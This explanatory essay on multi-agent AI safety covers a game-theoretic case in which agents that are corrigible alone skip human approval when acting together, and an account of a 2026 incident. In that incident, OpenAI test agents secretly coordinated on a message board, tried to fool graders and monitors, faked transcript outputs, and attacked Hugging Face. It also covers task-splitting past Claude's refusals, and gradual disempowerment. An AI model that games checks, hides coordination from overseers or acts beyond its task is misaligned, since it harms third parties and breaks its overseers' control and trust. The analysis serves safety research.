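where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time. Waiting therefore protects the agent from doing harm, at the risk that the human will wrongly refuse a good action. Agrawal and colleagues show that the agent prefers to wait exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

In other words, it waits if it is unsure enough about the value of the action.

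Agrawal and colleagues then add a second agent. The two agents choose at the same time, without communicating. One human oversees both, and everyone receives the same final value. The agents may have different beliefs about that value, and each knows the other's beliefs. If both act, the value is some function *f* of what the two actions would be worth separately. The paper looks for Nash equilibria, which are pairs of choices where neither agent would gain by changing only its own choice. The group is corrigible if it is an equilibrium for both agents to wait and no equilibrium exists in which an agent prefers not to wait.

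If the values add up, so that *f* = *u*₁ + *u*₂, agents that are corrigible alone remain corrigible together, however many there are. The second agent's choice adds the same amount to each of the first agent's options, so it doesn't affect which option is best. If the values combine differently, agents that are corrigible alone may not be corrigible together.

#### Two advertising campaigns

In Agrawal and colleagues' example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. σ is 1 for both campaigns and β is 1, so an agent on its own waits if its expectation is within 0.5 of zero, which is true of both agents.

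If both campaigns run, however, they share a budget, with 40% going to the first and 60% to the second:

*f* = 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂

Suppose agent 1 thinks that agent 2 will launch without asking. Campaign 2 will then run whatever agent 1 does, and launching campaign 1 as well moves 40% of the budget to it. The value that agent 1 adds is

*f* − *u*₂ = 0.4 × (*u*₁ − *u*₂)

Agent 1 expects this to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384. If the two values are independent, the variance is 0.4² × (1 + 1) = 0.32, and half of that is 0.16. Since 0.384 is more than 0.16, agent 1 is now too confident to wait. The same calculation for agent 2 gives 0.576 against a limit of 0.36, so it launches too.

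The table shows what each agent expects from launching or waiting, with agent 1's figure first. It leaves out switching off, which is never the best choice.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Both agents would do well if both waited, but agent 1 can raise its payoff slightly, from 0.39 to 0.41, by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too. Both launching is the only equilibrium, with payoffs of −0.10 and 0.10, and the manager doesn't get to decide. Each agent would have been willing to ask the manager if it had been alone. With two agents, waiting means the manager might run only the other agent's campaign, which each agent expects to lose money.

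The theorem proves only that such cases exist. Agrawal and colleagues report finding them for many other ways of combining values, so they regard the additive case as the exception. The result depends on the human manager making mistakes, because waiting would never be worse than launching if the manager always chose the best option. Letting the agents communicate, or choose one after the other, could also make the problem better or worse. The agents in the proof calculate their best response exactly, which language models may not do.

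The agents in the example are also close to the limit of 0.5. If their expected values had been 0.2 and −0.2, agent 1 would have added 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, exactly the limit, and would have waited even if it expected agent 2 to launch. So a tester who knew how the budget worked could still test the agents one at a time, but would need a limit of 0.2 instead of 0.5.

A group can also be safer than its members. Suppose the values of two agents' actions add up, except for a fixed loss of 0.15 when both act. An agent that expects its own action to be worth 0.6 would not wait if alone. If it thinks the other agent will act, it expects to add only 0.45, so it waits.

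There is some evidence that, in practice, groups of language models behave worse than their individual members. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) found that teams of agents with business goals often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. The cause may be quite different from the one in the proof.

### Testing the agents' properties instead

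Cecilia Elena Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation, one of the organisations behind the $10 million call, doubts that simulated conflicts are the best place to start. In *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, she argues that toy experiments with current models can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in real situations.

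Her longer account, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, gives several reasons. Games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, are much simpler than real interactions. More complicated games make it harder to tell whether an agent is cooperative or just good at reasoning. The famous games also appear in models' training data, and small changes in wording can alter how models behave. A model may cooperate because it isn't competent enough to see what it could gain by cheating, which would falsely reassure its developers. Finally, a model may recognise an artificial scenario as a test.

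One of these objections has weakened. Opus 5 agreed on prices with its rivals and then broke the agreements for profit, so strategic incompetence no longer explains everything agents do in such tests. Evaluation awareness, however, has become a larger problem. Results do depend on wording, as Fish and colleagues found with their two sets of pricing instructions, but a company that deploys a pricing agent has to choose some wording, so the variation is worth measuring.

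Tilli proposes studying the properties of agents that affect how they deal with one another. She sorts these into five groups: what motivates an agent, how well it understands itself and others, how it communicates and keeps commitments, how it treats social norms, and how strategically it behaves. For each property, researchers would study how it affects interactions between agents and how much of it a given agent has. They could study trustworthiness, for example, by checking in many tasks whether an agent keeps its promises when doing so leaves it worse off. Several small tasks should be easier to disguise as ordinary work than one elaborate scenario.

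This supports much of the case for model-level work. Researchers can measure some of these properties in one agent at a time, and the developer can use the results to change the agent. But Tilli also holds that some properties appear only in relation to other agents, and that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another. Researchers can't answer her first question without having agents interact. She also accepts that simulations are useful for checking whether agents with certain properties produce the outcomes that researchers predicted. The funders of the $10 million call take a similar position. They cite her paper and invite research that connects the properties of agents to the results for a group, but they exclude training methods for cooperative agents if the evaluation covers only one agent or a pair.

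Tilli's main uncertainty is whether a badly defined property would make earlier results useless. The advertising agents show how that could happen. Both agents have the precise property "waits for approval when alone", but it leads to the wrong prediction. The stricter limit of 0.2 works, but only for someone who knows how the two campaigns share their budget. A firm can look up its own budget rule, but nobody has written down how actions combine when agents from different companies meet in a market or a shared codebase. Researchers would have to find out by running the agents together.

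## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Supporters of system-level work see this as a harm that tests of single agents could not have revealed. Supporters of model-level work answer that the agents were already trying to cheat, so better training of each one might have prevented the episode.

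Most of the public evidence is in two documents from 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. One of the three was Ajeya Cotra, who had proposed "sandwiching" in 2021. There was too much material for them to read, so they left most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that these copies made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about.

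### How the message board began

The messages started two months before the attack, during training. On 12 May, an agent needed a file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note asking for it on a server from which OpenAI's agents downloaded software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own. They could do this without hacking anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the notes. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around the same time.

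On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the server during a run of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a target program using one specified flaw. A security tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as an improvised message board, and advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet recognize the significance of the messages.

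Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards for these tests to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity were off, and the models refused fewer requests. Anderson adds that OpenAI had disabled monitoring. OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' reasoning, but security tools still monitored the network and raised alarms on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July.

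### Four days in July

The new tests involved at least tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. On 8 July, agents created a new message board by writing messages into the names of folders. The first message on the main board came from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the board.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible because the specified flaw gave no way into the target. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. OpenAI checked only the answers, so the agents could have submitted these and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected that a model would also read their transcripts to see whether they had used the specified flaw. They spent the following days trying to fool this second check.

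The agents divided up this work. One sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and others recruited volunteers for risky experiments. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier ExploitGym runs that would show how the scoring worked. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract confidential files. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it to the board, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

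Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. When it disclosed the intrusion three days later, it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, after another alarm on its own network, and said so publicly the next day.

The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one.

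| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labelled the main motive as understanding the scoring for about 60% of agents, and as getting solutions or records for about 30%. METR had no time to check these labels closely and found the two motives hard to tell apart. Both are forms of cheating, so the disagreement over motive does little to help decide between the model-level and system-level readings.

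### The case that contact made the difference

Hammond and colleagues had warned in 2025 that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no single member had. After the attack, some critics argued that the safety field had been fixated on single agents and was still analysing the incident in those terms. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* did treat it as a textbook case of one AI pursuing success in unintended ways, but it appeared before OpenAI revealed the message board at a security conference on 5 August.

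Anderson argues that safety often doesn't carry over from agents to groups. The best evidence for this in the incident is what the agents could do together. An agent working alone can't observe how OpenAI scores it, because OpenAI shuts it down once it submits its answer. On the message board, an agent about to finish could leave behind a small program to tell the others when scoring began. One of these programs revealed the beginning of the command that started the scoring. METR believes the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. But the agents never found a general way to fool the scoring in the period METR studied, so it is hard to say how much coordination helped them.

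A different incident shows how a group of agents can do harm while each one seems to behave acceptably. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude in a spying campaign. The hackers' system split the work into harmless-looking tasks for separate agents, and this got past both Claude's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. Testing each agent on its own task might not have revealed a problem.

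The evidence that contact with each other made the OpenAI agents more *willing* to do harm is weaker. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own chances, then tried to put it off. It decided to go ahead after a third agent told it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others. An ordinary test of one agent doesn't include this peer pressure. But only 21 of the 100 agents in the table mentioned helping others, and 25 mentioned an assignment.

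The group also sometimes restrained its members. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked for permission on the message board. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea. No agent alerted a human. METR found only three to six that considered it, and some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead.

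Anderson also warns that copies of a model may fail together. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests and a company runs 1,000 copies every day. If the failures are independent, about ten copies misbehave each day. If the failures depend on something the copies share, such as a message board, nothing may happen for 99 days and then all 1,000 may misbehave on the hundredth. Both cases average ten failures a day, so the company can't tell them apart from the 1% figure. The attack was closer to the second case. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% joined in.

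Contact between agents can also have effects that outlast the agents involved. Oak Hu and Alex Mallen argue in a Redwood Research analysis that coordination among today's agents could help later models take control, even if most models care only about their immediate tasks. For example, agents might pass harmful ideas on to their successors or leave a hidden way back into a company's systems. Something like this happened on a small scale on 19 July, when agents using a different unreleased OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server. They used these to regain administrator access without repeating the original break-in.

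### The case that the agents were already misaligned

Anderson himself supplies the main argument for the model-level reading. He writes that agents were unlikely to discover the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to influence. Figures from OpenAI support this. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

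(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer. This fits the simple explanation that a very persistent agent with an impossible task keeps trying until only forbidden methods are left.

By OpenAI's own account, its training had encouraged this behaviour. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model built partly for persistence and teamwork. When OpenAI later reviewed its training records, it found that attempts to cheat and to probe surrounding systems had increased during training, and that some had been rewarded. In one case, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden piece of software by observing how it responded to inputs. Instead, it broke into the system where OpenAI stored the software, copied it and received a reward. The Decoder reports that METR wanted incident investigations to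 examine whether misbehaviour came from particular training runs, but METR's agreement with OpenAI left that question out.

Changing the conditions for each agent can greatly affect its behavior. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it had the instructions and software that customers get. Anthropic's simulation of the attack also suggests this, since the version of Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack sometimes attacked, while the released Claude models did not.

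Would a hundredfold improvement have been enough? Suppose that each agent has a probability *p* of finding a way to start an attack, and that others will follow if one succeeds. With *N* agents acting independently,

chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, an attack is practically certain with 20,000 agents. Making each agent a hundred times safer reduces the chance to 18%, but with 200,000 of these safer agents it is 86%. These values of *p* are invented, and safer agents might also be less likely to follow. Still, a failure rate that is acceptable for one agent may be far too high for a large group. A developer setting a target for each agent therefore needs to know the size of the group and how readily others follow.

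The training evidence also complicates the model-level reading. OpenAI gives its models an official tool for working with other agents, and believes that training with this tool taught them to look for other agents even when the tool was unavailable. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Each individual agent had the habit of looking for others, so OpenAI could try to train it out of the model. But seeing the habit required looking at what agents did when they found traces of one another.

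### What each kind of work could have caught

A model-level test could have found the tendency to cheat. OpenAI could have given one agent an impossible task, left a forbidden way around it, and counted how often the agent took that route. The test would have been much like Anthropic's sandbox test, and it would have taken little extra work because OpenAI already had the tasks and the agents. OpenAI created an evaluation of this kind only after the attack.

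Monitoring the agents' reasoning could have caught the attack while it was under way. OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about the board and their plans. They seemed to worry that a program would judge their actions, but not that anyone would read their reasoning.

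The cost of monitoring would have been manageable. METR's analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, roughly $300 per transcript, but it involved a dozen searches of the whole collection and a lot of follow-up. A monitor that reads each transcript once should cost far less. Anderson doubts that monitors of individual agents are enough, because they can miss harm that is divided into innocent-looking parts.

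Monitors also need accurate records. The agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and METR found at least 96 transcripts with false results of this kind, all of them small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, which came from transcripts OpenAI provided.

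System-level work could have tested whether the agents were actually isolated. One agent could have left a harmless note on every service it could reach while a second agent looked for the notes. This would probably have exposed the package server as a channel between agents in an afternoon. A small trial could then have shown how agents used such a channel. Fifty agents might have been enough, since about that many were working together within hours of the main board's creation.

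OpenAI had better evidence of a multi-agent risk than a trial would have given. Its agents had been using a message board since May, and staff had identified it by 27 June. OpenAI also controlled every agent involved and could have stopped the run. Despite this feedback and control, it missed the danger because nobody treated messages between agents as a safety finding in themselves.

### An experiment that would separate the readings

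The simplest experiment would be to give the same agents the same impossible tasks, with and without contact. METR's data can't replace this experiment because they cover only agents that used the board. Comparing those agents with the thousands that never found the board would also be misleading, since the agents that found it were probably already more inclined to cheat.

The timing suggests that contact between the agents determined the target and scale of the attack. Roughly 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed that the method for extracting files worked, and more than 90% eventually took part. In those few hours, the information on the board changed while their tasks stayed the same. This doesn't show that contact made the agents willing to break rules, because most had been trying to cheat before they heard of the Hugging Face plan.

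A better design would also vary what the agents learn from one another. Researchers could run one real agent at a time in a sealed copy of the test and write the other agents' messages themselves.

| What the agent finds on the server | What it would test |
|---|---|
| No messages | How often the agent attacks by itself |
| Useful technical findings, with no mention of an attack | The effect of information |
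| Reports that others are attacking, with no useful details | The effect of example |
| Both | Whether the two reinforce each other |

If attacks were almost as common with no messages as with both kinds, the model-level reading would be correct about the agents' willingness. If reports of other agents' behaviour greatly increased attacks, even among agents that had shown no interest in cheating, that would be the evidence the system-level reading currently lacks. Repeating the experiment with a retrained model would show whether better training also protects an agent from other agents' influence.

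With written messages, researchers would need about 80 runs per condition to detect a rise in attacks from 20% to 40% with the usual standards of statistical reliability. Live groups would need many more, because agents on one board influence each other and can't count as independent observations. Eighty boards with 50 agents each would take 4,000 runs. But only live groups could show how an attack develops as agents respond to one another, so it would make sense to start with written messages and use live groups to check the most important results.

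Nobody outside OpenAI can run the experiment on the main model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and METR had no access to it. GPT-5.6 Sol is available, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents.

*Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, by Tim Hua and Aditya Singh, proposes first telling the model that OpenAI's researchers are watching closely. If attacks became rarer, that would suggest the model knew OpenAI did not want them. This is a useful test of the model's understanding, but it would not show what effect contact between agents had.

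Some published experiments cover parts of the question. Anthropic's comparison of cooperating and independent agents measured how many software flaws they could find, not whether they would attack anyone. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* compared the conduct of teams and single agents, but its agents were supposed to work together. Anderson also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is currently easy to limit, but he suspects that such spread is hard to simulate realistically. AISI's test of Mythos 5 provides a second real case, in which agents in separate runs coordinated through public code repositories, but it also lacked a comparison group of agents without contact.

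### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped running ExploitGym on 20 July and removed the package server from the research environment. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. Its August plan requires risky code to run inside isolated virtual machines, behind two separate network barriers. Agents in high-risk tests are no longer allowed direct or indirect access to the live internet, though some can use stored copies of web pages.

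OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluations. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is building tools to halt a whole class of tests at once.

Most of these measures strengthen the barriers around agents or the checks on each one, but two deal directly with how agents interact. OpenAI plans more training and testing to make agents resistant to messages from unverified channels, and its new rules for escalating incidents will cover unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs. Under these rules, the message board that staff found on 27 June would have been a reason to escalate even if the agents had done no damage.

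Resistance to other agents' messages could have drawbacks. Anderson points out that developers want agents that ignore a misbehaving group but still cooperate when they should, and that don't pursue their own tasks so stubbornly that they fight other agents or resist correction. A test that only counted how often an agent ignored its peers would reward some of the wrong behaviour. For instance, the agent that planned to email a stranger gave up the plan because it listened to another agent.

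## Gradual disempowerment: a systemic risk with few measurements

The agents that attacked Hugging Face left transcripts, so investigators could reconstruct what happened almost hour by hour. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk that might leave no such record. It argues that people could lose control of their own societies over many years, without an attack, a disobedient model or any particular day on which it happened. The fourth premise, that system-level work lacks experiments, measures and anyone able to act, held up poorly for pricing software, where sellers' records gave economists good data, but it is much more likely to hold here.

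### How people could lose their influence

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures mostly provide things that people want. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also need people to do the work, pay taxes and carry out orders. This second reason is easy to underrate because every society so far has needed people for these things.

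AI weakens people's economic influence as both workers and consumers once it can do most jobs better or more cheaply than they can. A firm that insists on human staff then loses business to one that doesn't, and a strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' work. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70%. If wages shrink, people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want.

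An idea that ruined the people who held it has usually died out with them. If AI systems write, select and spread most of what people read, such an idea could survive without human followers. Governments have also relied on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave states a reason to educate them and grant them rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI companies to today's "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. An automated police force would have no officers who might refuse an order.

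Each loss makes the others more likely. Companies that grow rich on AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them grow richer. Even the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay every citizen an income, would make people depend on the state at a time when it needed them less.

People could end up richer than they are today and still have almost no say in what the economy produces or what the government does. In the worst case, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and many people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

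### Why obedient models would not prevent it

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year in tax, $80 billion from workers and $20 billion from AI companies. If a tenth of the workers stop working for a year, it loses about $8 billion. If the shares reverse over the next twenty years, the same strike would cost it about $2 billion, and its financial reason to negotiate would be a quarter of what it was.

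Every model in this invented country may have done what its user asked. Managers asked for lower costs and got them. The finance minister asked whether schools or power stations would bring in more revenue and got an honest answer, which was different from the answer in the previous generation. Testing any of these models alone would reveal no fault, just as the problem with restaurant assistants doesn't appear until a whole town uses them. More reliable models could even speed up the change by making it more attractive to replace people.

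The example leaves out that the workers can still vote the government out. The argument therefore relies on the historical claim that governments respect votes partly because they need the voters for other things. If democratic institutions can survive without that need, the loss of bargaining power matters much less.

### Why it is hard to test

Anthropic can run the same sandbox scenarios on each new model, but researchers can't observe how the same country would have developed without AI. The effects may take decades to appear, and many other things will change over that time. Comparing countries is of limited help because they trade with one another and their citizens may use the same few models.

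Familiar statistics can also be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified economic model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before AI can do all of them. In that economy, someone watching wages for signs of trouble would see none for most of the transition.

The deeper problem is that researchers have no agreed measure of influence. One could try to measure how strongly a government responds to what people want:

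responsiveness = (rise in the chance that a policy passes) / (rise in public support for it)

Suppose 20 points of extra support used to raise a policy's chance of passing by 10 points, and now raise it by only 2. Responsiveness has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, which suggests that citizens have lost influence. But a government that used AI to persuade citizens to want what it had already planned would score well on this measure. Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them, so a measure that takes those preferences as given can miss a large part of the risk.

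*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale for human influence from 0 (none) to 1 (strong and effective). It acknowledges that deciding which forms of influence matter requires judgment, and it does not specify how influence is distributed. The score might therefore stay the same even if control passed from millions of voters to a few owners of AI companies.

### 1.5 million missing jobs and 208,000 layoffs

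Job loss from AI should be the easiest part of the argument to measure because governments have counted jobs for generations, but two US figures from late 2026 show that much disagreement remains.

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, compares white-collar employment with its trend from 2005 to 2019. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, there would be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if that trend had continued, but there are about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. The researchers think most of the gap comes from companies not hiring, rather than from layoffs.

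Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (IBTimes UK, *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs*, 2026). The figure leaves out hiring freezes and people who left and were not replaced, and some of the announced cuts may never have taken place.

The two numbers measure different things, so they can both be right even though the first is about seven times the second. A company that stops recruiting graduates widens the gap without laying anyone off, while a designer who loses a job to AI and finds another office job is counted in the layoffs but doesn't affect the gap.

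Each figure also has its own weakness. The 1.5 million figure assumes that the old trend would have continued. If factors unrelated to AI would have slowed white-collar employment growth by about 220,000 jobs a year after 2019 anyway, there would be no gap. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The consultancy McKinsey cites economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who attribute much of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners.

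The layoff count depends on the reasons companies choose to give. A separate count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 AI-related job cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. The usefulness of AI can't have changed that much from one month to the next, so some of this movement probably reflects when companies announce cuts and how they explain them.

Goldman Sachs also uses a model to estimate AI's effect without relying on companies' explanations. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs* (2026) reports that the model's estimate of the net loss in affected industries was about 11,000 jobs a month in June. If that rate had held since May 2023, the total would be about 460,000, more than double the layoff count but less than a third of the gap.

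Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can miss job losses that AI causes. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) describes a survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Of the firms that use AI, 11% had reduced their staff in the past year, compared with 12% of those that don't. The OECD concluded that AI has not been a major cause of job losses. That is probably right about firms' own decisions to cut staff. But if a firm with AI takes customers from one without it, the second firm may be the one that lays people off, which raises the figure for firms that don't use AI.

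There is some evidence of a narrower effect on beginners. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for entry-level positions was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the whole economy. This pattern is more specific than a general shortage of jobs, and higher interest rates alone would not obviously produce it.

Even perfect employment figures would be a poor measure of people's influence. Retired people have no jobs, but they vote, own property and have considerable political power. Conversely, a country could keep everyone employed while its people lost much of their control, because managers and officials approved whatever their AI systems recommended. Researchers can use job data to test whether AI is replacing human labour, but they need different evidence to test whether people lose influence as a result.

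### Indicators that researchers have proposed

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures for each of the three systems. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they propose measuring how much widely consumed content comes from people and how many people have close relationships with AI. Their political indicators include AI's role in courts and policymaking, and the complexity of legislation, which is a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law.

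Indicators would also track effects that pass from one societal system to another, such as AI's use in lobbying. These indicators may be the most valuable, because the argument depends on losses of human influence reinforcing one another across systems, but they are also the hardest to build.

Several of the simpler measures are feasible now, but their validity is doubtful. Laws can become more complicated without AI, for example, and a company might record that a person made every important decision when that person had only clicked "approve". Kulveit and colleagues accept that researchers often lack an outside reference point for checking such measures, and they leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

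The Anthropic Economic Index already measures something close to the first step of the argument. It sorts conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved and by whether the user hands over a task or works through it with the model. A shift towards handing over whole tasks would be evidence that AI is taking on more of the work. It wouldn't show who was losing influence, because a manager who delegates a report to Claude may gain control while the colleague who used to write it loses some. McKinsey's *Rethinking early-career talent in the agentic organization* reports that separate Anthropic research, published in March 2026, found signs of slower hiring of young people into some jobs exposed to AI but limited effects on overall unemployment.

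### A study of 1.5 million conversations

The largest attempt to measure disempowerment directly also came from Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could wrongly tell this person that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into caring less about nature, or write a public comment that misrepresents their view.

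Researchers can't see a user's real values in a transcript, so the study mainly measures *potential*, or whether a conversation could have had one of these effects. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". It also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted.

| Type of distortion | Example of a severe case | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs of actual harm |
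|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

The highest rate, 0.076%, is about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Milder cases are more common, and their frequency depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% for software development.

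The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people can act on bad advice and never return to say so. The ratings are also rough. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of "none", "mild" and "moderate".

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether Claude changed or different people began leaving ratings. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which is worrying because developers train models on people's preferences. However, when the researchers tested one such training signal, it had little effect on the behaviour either way.

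### A nearby quantity that is easier to count

Sharma and colleagues say they were interested in all forms of disempowerment but studied an individual form because it is "tractable to investigate". Their definition explicitly excludes a case close to the one Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which someone sees clearly and acts on their own values but the world doesn't reflect those values.

Suppose that, in the forest example, Claude gives the user accurate information and drafts a comment that expresses their view perfectly. The study would find no problem, but the user still has no influence if the planning office uses AI to process the comments and follows the AI's recommendation regardless of the comments' content. Conversely, a man whose chatbot encourages his belief that his neighbours are spying on him has been harmed, but the planning office works as well as before.

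The sample also misses much of the activity that matters for the systemic argument. It covers consumer chats, not the business systems through which companies are more likely to replace staff. The first filter removes purely technical work. Programming is an obvious place to look for AI replacing human labour, but software development, which accounts for about 40% of conversations, has one of the lowest rates of distortion.

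The researchers suggest a link between the two kinds of disempowerment. They expect teams of people and AI to compete with people working alone before AI competes with people by itself. If the mixed teams win because they are more efficient, and their members have handed their judgement to the AI, economically and culturally important work will gradually stop reflecting human values. This is plausible, but the researchers don't test it. One risk could even rise as the other falls. An assistant that never flatters anyone or distorts a fact would score very well, and people would have excellent reasons to give it more of their work.

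The study is still useful for reducing the harm it measures, because it gives Anthropic a baseline to compare with later counts after retraining its models. But a falling rate would be weak evidence that people were keeping their influence over institutions.

### Critics and replies

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that this is a separate risk. The versions he finds convincing involve either misaligned AI or a small group gaining power over everyone else. He argues that if AI takes all the jobs, income will go to the owners of capital, who will be human. They will also pay for culture, so they can reward content that is good for them. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies are few enough to coordinate, and they would have honest AI advisers to warn them of any danger to their own position. Davidson guesses that a scenario in which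 all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

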